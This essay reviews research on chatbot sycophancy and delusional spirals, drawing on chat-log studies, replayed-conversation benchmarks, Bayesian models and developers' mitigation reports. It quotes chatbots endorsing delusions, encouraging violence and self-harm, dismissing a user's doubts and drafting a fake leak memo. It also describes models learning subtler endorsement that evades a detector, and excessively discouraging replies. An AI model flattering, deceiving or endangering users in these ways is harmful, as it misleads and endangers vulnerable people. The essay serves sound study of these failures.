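*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots wrote to 19 users who reported being psychologically harmed by them. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users, and journalists referred others. Their chat logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

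The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots write, such as claims that the chatbot is conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 of Gemini's decisions, 77.9% matched the majority view of three human readers. Accuracy varied widely between codes and was poor for some of the most serious ones.

Logs like these can't show that agreement caused the harm. Every participant reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so there is no comparison with people who talked to the same chatbot for as long and stayed well. Those people may have received just as much flattery. A user's growing conviction could also have led the chatbot to agree more, rather than the other way around. Moore and colleagues state that their findings are correlational. The logs are even weaker evidence about which part of training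 produced the replies.

A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models on 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each, taken from 18 of these users. For each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which another AI model graded. This allows better comparisons because every model answered the same messages, so differences in their replies can't come from differences between users.

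| Percentage of replies | Affirm the user | Endorse a delusion | Facilitate violence | Facilitate self-harm | Discourage self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9 | 85.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 36.7 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
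| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 32.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

For each column, the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown that behaviour. Because the columns use different conversations, comparing models within a column is safer than comparing across columns.

The difference between the original chatbots and the rerun of GPT-4o shows how much this selection matters. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85.4% to 36.7% when it answered the same messages again. Some of that fall was inevitable, because a second try at the worst stretches of a conversation will usually produce something milder. The rerun also left out ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of earlier conversations. The rates in the top row describe conversations at their worst and are a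 poor guide to what GPT-4o usually wrote.

### Delusions

Averaged over the 19 participants, 65% of the chatbots' messages in the full logs affirmed the user, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages. Human readers confirmed nine of the 12 endorsements they checked, so this figure is more reliable than many of the others. They confirmed only four of the 13 attributions of grand significance they checked, so the 37.5% figure is much less reliable.

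Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages, about half the rate at which the chatbots endorsed them. Longer messages give a grader more to find, which may account for part of the difference. But in the researchers' summaries of the logs, chatbots also contributed ideas of their own. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot gave a wrong explanation of some physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a new framework for physics, which they then developed together.

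A habit of agreeing can't explain these cases by itself, because the user did not yet hold the belief. A broader habit of pleasing the user could, since somebody who asks for astonishing insights will probably be disappointed by a textbook answer. A third log is harder to explain either way. The user brought up articles and other people's accounts that were evidence against the chatbot being sentient, and the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger. A model that simply deferred to the user would have accepted the doubts. Perhaps the chatbot was agreeing with the belief the user had held longest, or perhaps it was continuing a thriller that the two of them had, in effect, been writing together.

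*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, under more controlled conditions. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas about themselves or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted half of the conversations into the ChatGPT website, and the rest went through the API, the connection that programmers use. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and treating delusions as true. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

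These results depend heavily on how and when one tests. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, so the *DelusionEval* figures, which come from APIs, may not match what people see in the companies' apps. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. Such a rapid reversal suggests that a developer can change this behaviour without building a new model.

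In *DelusionEval*, OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the incentive conflict explanation, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. If missing competence were the cause, GPT-4o should have endorsed delusions less often, since it was generally the more capable model. However, the two models differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so GPT-4o's additional training on approval may not be why it endorsed more delusions.

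GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of replies but affirmed the user in 61.7% of replies in the stretches of conversation chosen for affirmation. GPT-4 Turbo affirmed users about as often and endorsed delusions 15 times as often. A chatbot can evidently stay encouraging while almost never treating a delusion as true. Training may tend to produce warmth and endorsement together, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, but developers can separate them.

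### Risky plans

Risky plans have the least evidence. None of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes covers reckless decisions that don't involve violence or self-harm, so nobody has counted how often the chatbots supported them. Their summaries do mention a few such decisions. The user who believed they could see into the future decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another user began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

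In the ChatGPT audit, one simulated user was suspicious of vaccines. GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, wrote it, and said that it read like a real leak. It then suggested adding the memo to a case file for the user's mother. Rules against dangerous advice don't prevent this, perhaps because each step seems harmless or creative.

Williams and colleagues' experiment with undecided users comes closest to testing whether training on approval causes this behaviour. In it, approval taught a model to push people towards choices that would hurt them. But the researchers had arranged for those who went ahead to enjoy it and then reward the chatbot, and they call this set-up unrealistic. Real users often discover that a plan was bad only weeks or months later, when they are no longer rating the conversation in which they made it. This delay creates a milder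 version of the same incentive, because the training data includes their initial approval but not their later regret.

Violent plans are the gravest that the logs record. Moore and colleagues checked by hand every user message that Gemini had labelled as violent, and confirmed 82. They estimate that in the three messages after such a statement, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 59.6% of the time, discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which seems to be a slip, since the introduction says a third and the chart says 33.3%.)

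These percentages mostly describe how chatbots answered two people, because only two participants wrote more than four of the violent messages. Gemini labelled the chatbots' replies, and when human readers checked ten that it had marked as facilitating violence, they agreed with it on three. The true rate of encouragement could therefore be well below a third.

One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and that if he still wanted revenge, he should take it with her beside him. This reply affirmed his beliefs that she was a person and that the company had killed her, which were his reasons for wanting revenge. A reply that endorses a delusion can therefore support a dangerous plan without mentioning it. A safety rule that looks only for encouragement of violence would miss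 that endorsement.

Most of the models tested on the replayed conversations seldom facilitated violence or discouraged it. GPT-5.4 facilitated it in 0.7% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6.0%, while Grok 4.20 did so about as often as the original chatbots. GPT-5.4 was unusual in discouraging violence in about half of its replies, compared with 16% for Opus 4.7 and 7.2% for GPT-4o.

### Self-harm

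Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, which is the only one of these figures that measures endorsement. One set of replies can count in more than one category.

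Ten per cent of 69 is about seven cases. The sample is again narrower than it looks, since only three participants wrote more than four of the messages. Human readers checked ten replies for this code and confirmed three. Even a handful of such replies is alarming, but the data can't support a precise rate.

Chatbots discouraged self-harm about three times as often as they discouraged violence, and encouraged it about a third as often. The researchers had confirmed that the users' messages stated the violent or suicidal thoughts explicitly, so difficulty in recognising them is a poor explanation for the difference. Stronger training against encouraging suicide would explain it. But there were so few users that the difference may reflect what these particular people wrote. The man with the AI girlfriend, for example, had spent a long time building a story in which violence made sense.

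*DelusionEval* gives better evidence that the harms respond to different pressures. Gemini 3.1 Pro never facilitated self-harm in the replayed conversations, yet it endorsed delusions in 32.1% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern less strongly. A model can evidently be reliable about suicide and still endorse delusions, as one would expect if developers had trained against the first harm and left approval to shape more of the model's behavior on the second. Grok 4.20 is the exception, since it facilitated self-harm at a rate of 7.0%, matching the original chatbots.

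Trained agreeableness explains why chatbots encourage harm better than it explains why they fail to protect users. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B never facilitated self-harm and endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%. It was one of the least agreeable models in the test and also the least protective. Such a model may be missing the warning signs or may have had little training in how to respond to them, and rewarding it less for agreement would not help with either problem.

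GPT-5.4 did best, discouraging self-harm in 70% of replies. Some of the other 30% may have answered messages that did not call for discouragement, because the grader scored every reply in a stretch and users did not mention suicide in every message. But when the researchers included the 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the stretch, the share of replies that did not discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

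## What memory and long conversations add

A chatbot's parameters are set in training and don't change during a conversation, so if GPT-5.4 discourages self-harm less often after 350 extra messages, those messages caused the change. Before each reply, the model reads its context, which is the conversation so far and any notes the company has saved about the user. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, note that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some current models can read several hundred times as much.

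A long context could make endorsement more common because a model trained to please can use it to infer what a particular user wants to hear. It could also have this effect for reasons that have little to do with approval, for instance by giving the model a story to continue.

### A profile of the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's agreement depends on what it has read about the user. They generated 3,298 messages, each making a claim and tailored to one of 953 invented users. They sent these messages to 14 models under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the message. In the other 12, it first read a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), or both.

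A matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from roughly 22%. The rate rose in all 14 models, and the increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. So neither a long context nor the presence of a profile is enough to explain the increase.

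This looks like a model using information about a user to please them, but a matching profile may also have made the claim seem more believable, because the researchers had tailored each message to its user. For example, a boast about one's cooking sounds more plausible from someone whose profile mentions years of restaurant work.

The profile mattered less when other text came between it and the message. It added 3.87 points when that text was a technical conversation and 1.82 when it was a conversation with the user the profile described, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. Conversations with an invented user raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points even without a profile, and even when a different invented user wrote the final message.

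The user's attitude to disagreement affected inappropriate agreement more than any profile did. Without personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which users signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, and with 14.0% of messages in which they welcomed disagreement. Trained agreeableness predicts this gap, since raters also favoured agreement more strongly when users didn't want to be contradicted. If the only problem were that the models couldn't recognise bad claims, they should have agreed inappropriately about equally often in both cases. But the grader considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, which may account for part of the gap.

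### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations between 38 American students and GPT-4.1 Mini. The students asked their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which readers had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. With no context, between 30% and 73% of replies were sycophantic, depending on the model.

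Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student's conversations revealed about them, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Surprisingly, the full conversations it came from raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile had more influence than the information in it. If so, much of the increase came from the models following an instruction, and a company could reduce it by rewording the prompt.

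By contrast, Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversations but not clearly so with the profiles, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Three models also became more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, when given machine-generated conversations that contained nothing about the student. These conversations were mostly factual questions and writing tasks, fairly similar to the technical text that slightly reduced agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

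After the April 2025 update, OpenAI noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. But memory can also hold warning signs. In its 2026 update, OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The company reports that the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that ran across several conversations.

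### How agreement can mislead a rational user

In these experiments the user's side of the conversation is fixed. In real life, a user may come back more convinced after a chatbot agrees with them, make a stronger claim, and get agreement again. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. The simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives, so careless thinking can't explain any false belief she ends up with.

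Suppose vaccines are safe and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it sycophantically reports or invents whatever one piece of evidence best supports the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.

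The user believes the chatbot is always impartial. Each alarming item therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring item divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she must hear 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she becomes this sure is below 1%. With an always sycophantic chatbot that could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became this sure within 100 rounds. Even at π = 0.1, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

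Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helps, but a chatbot that reports only true evidence can still choose which to report. When the user voices doubt about vaccines, a truthful sycophant can find an alarming item unless both pieces are reassuring, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. When she says vaccines are safe, it reports an alarming item only if both pieces are alarming, which happens 0.4², or 16%, of the time. If q is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then with π = 1

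chance that the next item is alarming = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q).

This passes 50% when q is about 0.71. The conversation tends to lead her back to the truth when q is below that value and further from it when q is above. An undecided user who by chance hears three more alarming items than reassuring ones reaches 77%, after which the chatbot's true statements are more likely to deepen her mistake than to correct it.

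Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often as they talk. She was much less likely to become certain of the falsehood, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is still a useful source, so she is right to give its evidence some weight, but she can't tell whether a run of agreeable evidence comes from flattery or from her being right. More frequent flattery is easier to detect, and the risk fell once π reached 0.6. If the chatbot could only select true evidence, however, the risk kept rising with π, probably because selective use of true evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

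Real users have had the same trouble. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but this did not end his delusion.

This model describes the user and doesn't cover training. The researchers set π by hand, and the result would be the same if the flattery came from pretraining, a system prompt or a human friend. The model also assumes that the user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, which is truer of an isolated person than of most users. Its most useful finding here is that a spiral can happen without the chatbot getting worse. The simulated chatbot has no memory and reacts only to the user's latest opinion, so a small, constant tendency to agree can be enough.

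Evidence from real conversations is consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot, though it can't prove one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from users with delusions. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other's delusional statements fits the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) found that paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other in 300 simulated conversations. However, GPT-4o-mini played both parts, so the simulation is better evidence of how chatbots adapt than of how people do.

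### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Since the model's parameters stay the same, the training must be losing influence over the replies.

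Nicholls and colleagues measured how a long delusional conversation changes the replies of five models. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun working with Lee on a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers gave the models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's replies as the models' own. They then sent the same 12 test messages each time and rated the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

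GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with none of the conversation to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. The model apparently still followed a safety rule about medication but no longer resisted the delusion. When Lee suggested stopping his psychiatric medication, GPT-4o recommended talking to the prescriber, but it also accepted the idea that mood stabilisers were dulling his perception of the simulation and proposed logging what he perceived without them.

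Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer over the same conversation, challenging the delusion more and showing more concern as the context grew. They often used the established relationship to do this, taking responsibility for earlier replies so that the change wouldn't feel like a betrayal. Grok 4.1 Fast did badly even without earlier conversation, scoring 1.65 on the first message. Each combination of model, context and message got only one reply, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between GPT-4o and the two safer models is large.

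A longer conversation contains more evidence that the user is unwell, but also more examples of the chatbot playing along. Nicholls and colleagues say the models differ in whether they treat the earlier dialogue as a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate. So length alone does not defeat safety training, and the outcome depends on what developers have taught the model to do with a long conversation.

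### Mirroring and personalisation

Augustin and colleagues argue that sycophancy is only one of three chatbot tendencies that may combine to strengthen delusions, in what they call an "amplification spiral". The other two are linguistic alignment, or copying the user's words and sentence structure, and hyperpersonalised generation, or producing new material from the user's own history and ideas.

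Their examples show why agreement alone may be too narrow an explanation. One man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It complimented him on his "great eye", which is ordinary flattery, but then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. A chatbot that only agreed would have confirmed that the receipt was suspicious without adding these details.

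Training for user approval probably explains little of why chatbots copy a user's style. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which 16 language models adapted to the style of the dialogues they were completing, which the researchers who ran it attribute to pretraining. The role of approval in personalised invention is less clear, because a user who asks for hidden messages will presumably be more pleased by a chatbot that finds some. In Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Augustin says that mirroring and personalisation make people feel they are talking to someone rather than to a system. That might lead users to give the chatbot's agreement more weight, even if it agrees no more often. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that the three tendencies together cause delusions.

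### A trained habit or an established role

The experiments with profiles and everyday advice mostly fit the idea that training makes models tend to agree and that context brings this out. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, models agreed more when they had information about who the user was, and much more when the user didn't want to be contradicted. This is what we would expect from training that rewarded pleasing people. The instruction to personalise in Jain and colleagues' study could also explain some of the increase, but it hardly explains the effect of the user's attitude, which appeared without any profile.

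Trained agreeableness explains long delusional conversations less well. After 116 turns as Anima, a chatbot would most naturally continue as Anima. In their replayed conversations, Moore and colleagues estimate that every 100 additional messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and professions of attachment and similar behaviour by about six. They found no clear effect on sycophancy, the category that includes affirming and flattering the user. If length worked by strengthening a general tendency to please, sycophancy should have risen too. Similarly, the early version of GPT-4o that Nicholls and colleagues tested praised Lee only mildly but accepted nearly everything he believed.

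GPT-4o's response to doubt also suggests that it was playing a role. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it assured him that the glitches were real and that the two of them were on the right track, much as a chatbot in the real logs had dismissed its user's evidence that it wasn't sentient. The reassurance may have been another way of pleasing him, since a frightened man wants to hear that he isn't ill, but an explanation that covers both accepting and dismissing what the user says is difficult to test.

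Simple imitation of earlier replies doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Moore and colleagues' estimates account for how often the chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier in the conversation, and conversation length still had an effect. A better test would keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's earlier replies with cautious ones. If endorsement then fell sharply, the role would be the main cause, and if it hardly changed, the model would be responding to the user. None of these researchers ran this test.

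On present evidence, continuing a role is probably a separate cause of the worst endorsements, and training on approval did not create it. The two can still work together. A habit of agreeing makes the chatbot more likely to accept the first odd claim, and the conversation then gives it a reason to accept the next.

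## What happens when the reward is changed

If rewards for pleasing people made chatbots agreeable, different rewards should make them less so. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. According to GPT-5's system card, the safety report released with the model, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5.

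This is a fall of about 1.0 in log-odds, as large as the rise from 20% to 41% in the worked example. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole fall. The result also depends on OpenAI's choice of prompts, and GPT-5 still often flattered the simulated users in the ChatGPT audit.

### The users who missed GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction. This is fairly direct evidence of an incentive conflict, since OpenAI can measure both. If users disliked sycophancy as much as the April 2025 complaints suggested, reducing it should have pleased them. However, a less sycophantic model may also be less friendly, so lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that users missed being agreed with.

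The reaction to GPT-5 was ambiguous in the same way. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that users complained of cold, short answers, and that just over 24 hours after announcing GPT-4o's withdrawal, Altman promised to bring it back. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, pointed out that people without delusions can also form powerful bonds with a model, and argued that companies should give users several months to move to a new one.

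GPT-5 came with a choice of preset personalities. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, all of them met its internal standard for reducing sycophancy. Later in August, OpenAI made the default tone warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Those tests presumably didn't count "great start" as flattery, though saying it about a poor start would be flattery.

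Personality settings could ease the conflict by letting users choose a friendly tone without changing which beliefs the chatbot affirms. This works only if training a model to be warm doesn't make it less accurate, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, models trained to be warm affirmed more false beliefs. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### A penalty for agreement

OpenAI has not published the details of its sycophancy reward. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when RLHF amplifies sycophancy, also worked out the smallest change to the reward that would prevent it. When a user's message reveals a false belief, training would use

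corrected reward = reward − λ × A,

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The number λ is the agreement penalty. For a single prompt, the right penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where β is the optimisation pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

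In the worked example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and keeps endorsement at 20%. In the earlier example with a few unusually eloquent agreeing answers, corrections scored higher on average, so a developer looking at the averages would see no need for a penalty. However, the formula gives a penalty of 0.41 at a β of 5. At a β of 1 it gives zero, because such weak pressure doesn't increase endorsement.

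Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, measured by KL divergence. The limit applies only to how often the model agrees, so the smallest change lowers that rate to the limit and leaves the proportions among agreeing answers, and among corrections, as ordinary RLHF would have set them. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer does this. If ordinary RLHF would have made clear corrections more common than muddled ones, the penalty keeps that improvement, whereas abandoning RLHF on these prompts would lose it.

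Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty prevents agreement from rising on average, but it could still be too large or too small for individual prompts.

The penalty only stops RLHF from adding agreement, so any agreement the model learned earlier remains. This is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right about where agreement comes from. In the three model families they studied, emotional validation and indirect language rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while the base models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. Doubling the penalty to 0.40 in the worked example would cut endorsement further, to about 8%, but the model would no longer be the closest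 one to ordinary RLHF.

### Detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know that the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Penalizing all agreement would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. Outright endorsement is easy to spot, but Shapira and colleagues note that an answer can also endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. For example, a chatbot might eagerly ask what the next sign will be without ever saying that the user has a mission.

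Suppose that half of the endorsing answers in the worked example are this softer kind and that the detector misses them. With β at 5 and a penalty of 0.20, outright endorsement falls from 10% to about 9%, but soft endorsement rises from 10% to 23%. The developer would measure a small improvement even though total endorsement had risen from 20% to 32%. Training against the detector would have taught the model to endorse beliefs more subtly.

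Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its signal from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this made answers less sycophantic under best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because, over many rounds, the model can move towards answers that the probe misreads.

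Developers could instead try to remove sycophancy from the training data. Blank and colleagues found that filtering had little effect on preference training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) cite similar problems with supervised fine-tuning and conclude that no training-stage fix is established yet.

### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

Anthropic has described an attempt to change the reward in more detail than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) begins with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, the company found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

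In the relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness when they asked it to. Anthropic thinks pushback is part of the reason. Users objected to what Claude had written in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But at these rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate for relationships. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, most of the difference between relationships and other areas must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

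Anthropic focused on conversations about relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. It wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. The model in training answered each scenario twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. A judge applying written principles therefore replaced a user who might enjoy being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues favour this kind of feedback because it doesn't necessarily inherit raters' biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment showed that an AI judge can also pass on a preference for agreement.

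Anthropic tested the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as Opus 4.7's own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other kinds of personal advice. However, choosing conversations where older models failed may favour a newer model that fails in different places. Anthropic also acknowledges that many things change between model generations, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

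The spread to other kinds of advice matters because the incentive conflict explanation holds that models learn a general habit. If training on artificial quarrels about relationships made Claude less sycophantic about careers and money, then correcting the habit in one area may weaken it in others. But Opus 4.7 still endorsed some delusions in the replayed conversations.

### Newer models

Improvement since then has been uneven. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the company found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged that the claims would do little harm.

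Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model also covers suicide and self-harm. When a single message suggested that the user might be at risk, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time. It behaved appropriately throughout 60% of longer conversations through the API without a system prompt, and throughout 94% on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes guidance on these subjects. The sample was small, with a margin of error of 14 points on the 60%, so the model can't be ranked reliably against its predecessors. The gap between the two settings is still large, and much of the protection comes from instructions that another company using the model would have to supply itself.

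Anthropic's experts also noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief or help people regulate difficult emotions. It did so only in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic still regarded this as implicitly validating self-harm as a coping method, and changed the website's instructions to prevent it, with partial success. Explaining such replies may not require a reward for agreement, because a model trained to acknowledge feelings could easily also acknowledge that the harmful behaviour works.

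Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that its safeguard results had slipped somewhat. He was not worried, because most scores remained very high and he suspected the model was often right and the grading wrong.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user pressed for an unjustified conclusion over five messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 9%, but the scenarios were meant to be difficult, and the researchers favoured ones that another model had failed. Nearly all the failures they cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

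### Cold and discouraging replies

A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming unpleasant. Anthropic recorded a decrease in sycophancy with Sonnet 5, but also a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Pulipaka and colleagues studied this problem by scoring support separately from sycophancy. In another 110 scenarios, they checked whether the models acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left personal decisions to the user. They then repeated all the tests with a system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy, and tested four of the models with a third prompt that asked for accuracy and warmth.

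| Percentage of scenarios failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, support | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, support | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also increased failures of support in all eight, from 1.8% to 12.8% in Claude Fable 5.1. About half of these failures were severe. An example would be giving a correct lecture and no sympathy to a user who says someone humiliated them. The third prompt avoided nearly all of the coldness and still cut sycophancy by about half or more. This shows that a model can disagree without being cold, though the prompt may work less well elsewhere because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it against their own scoring rules.

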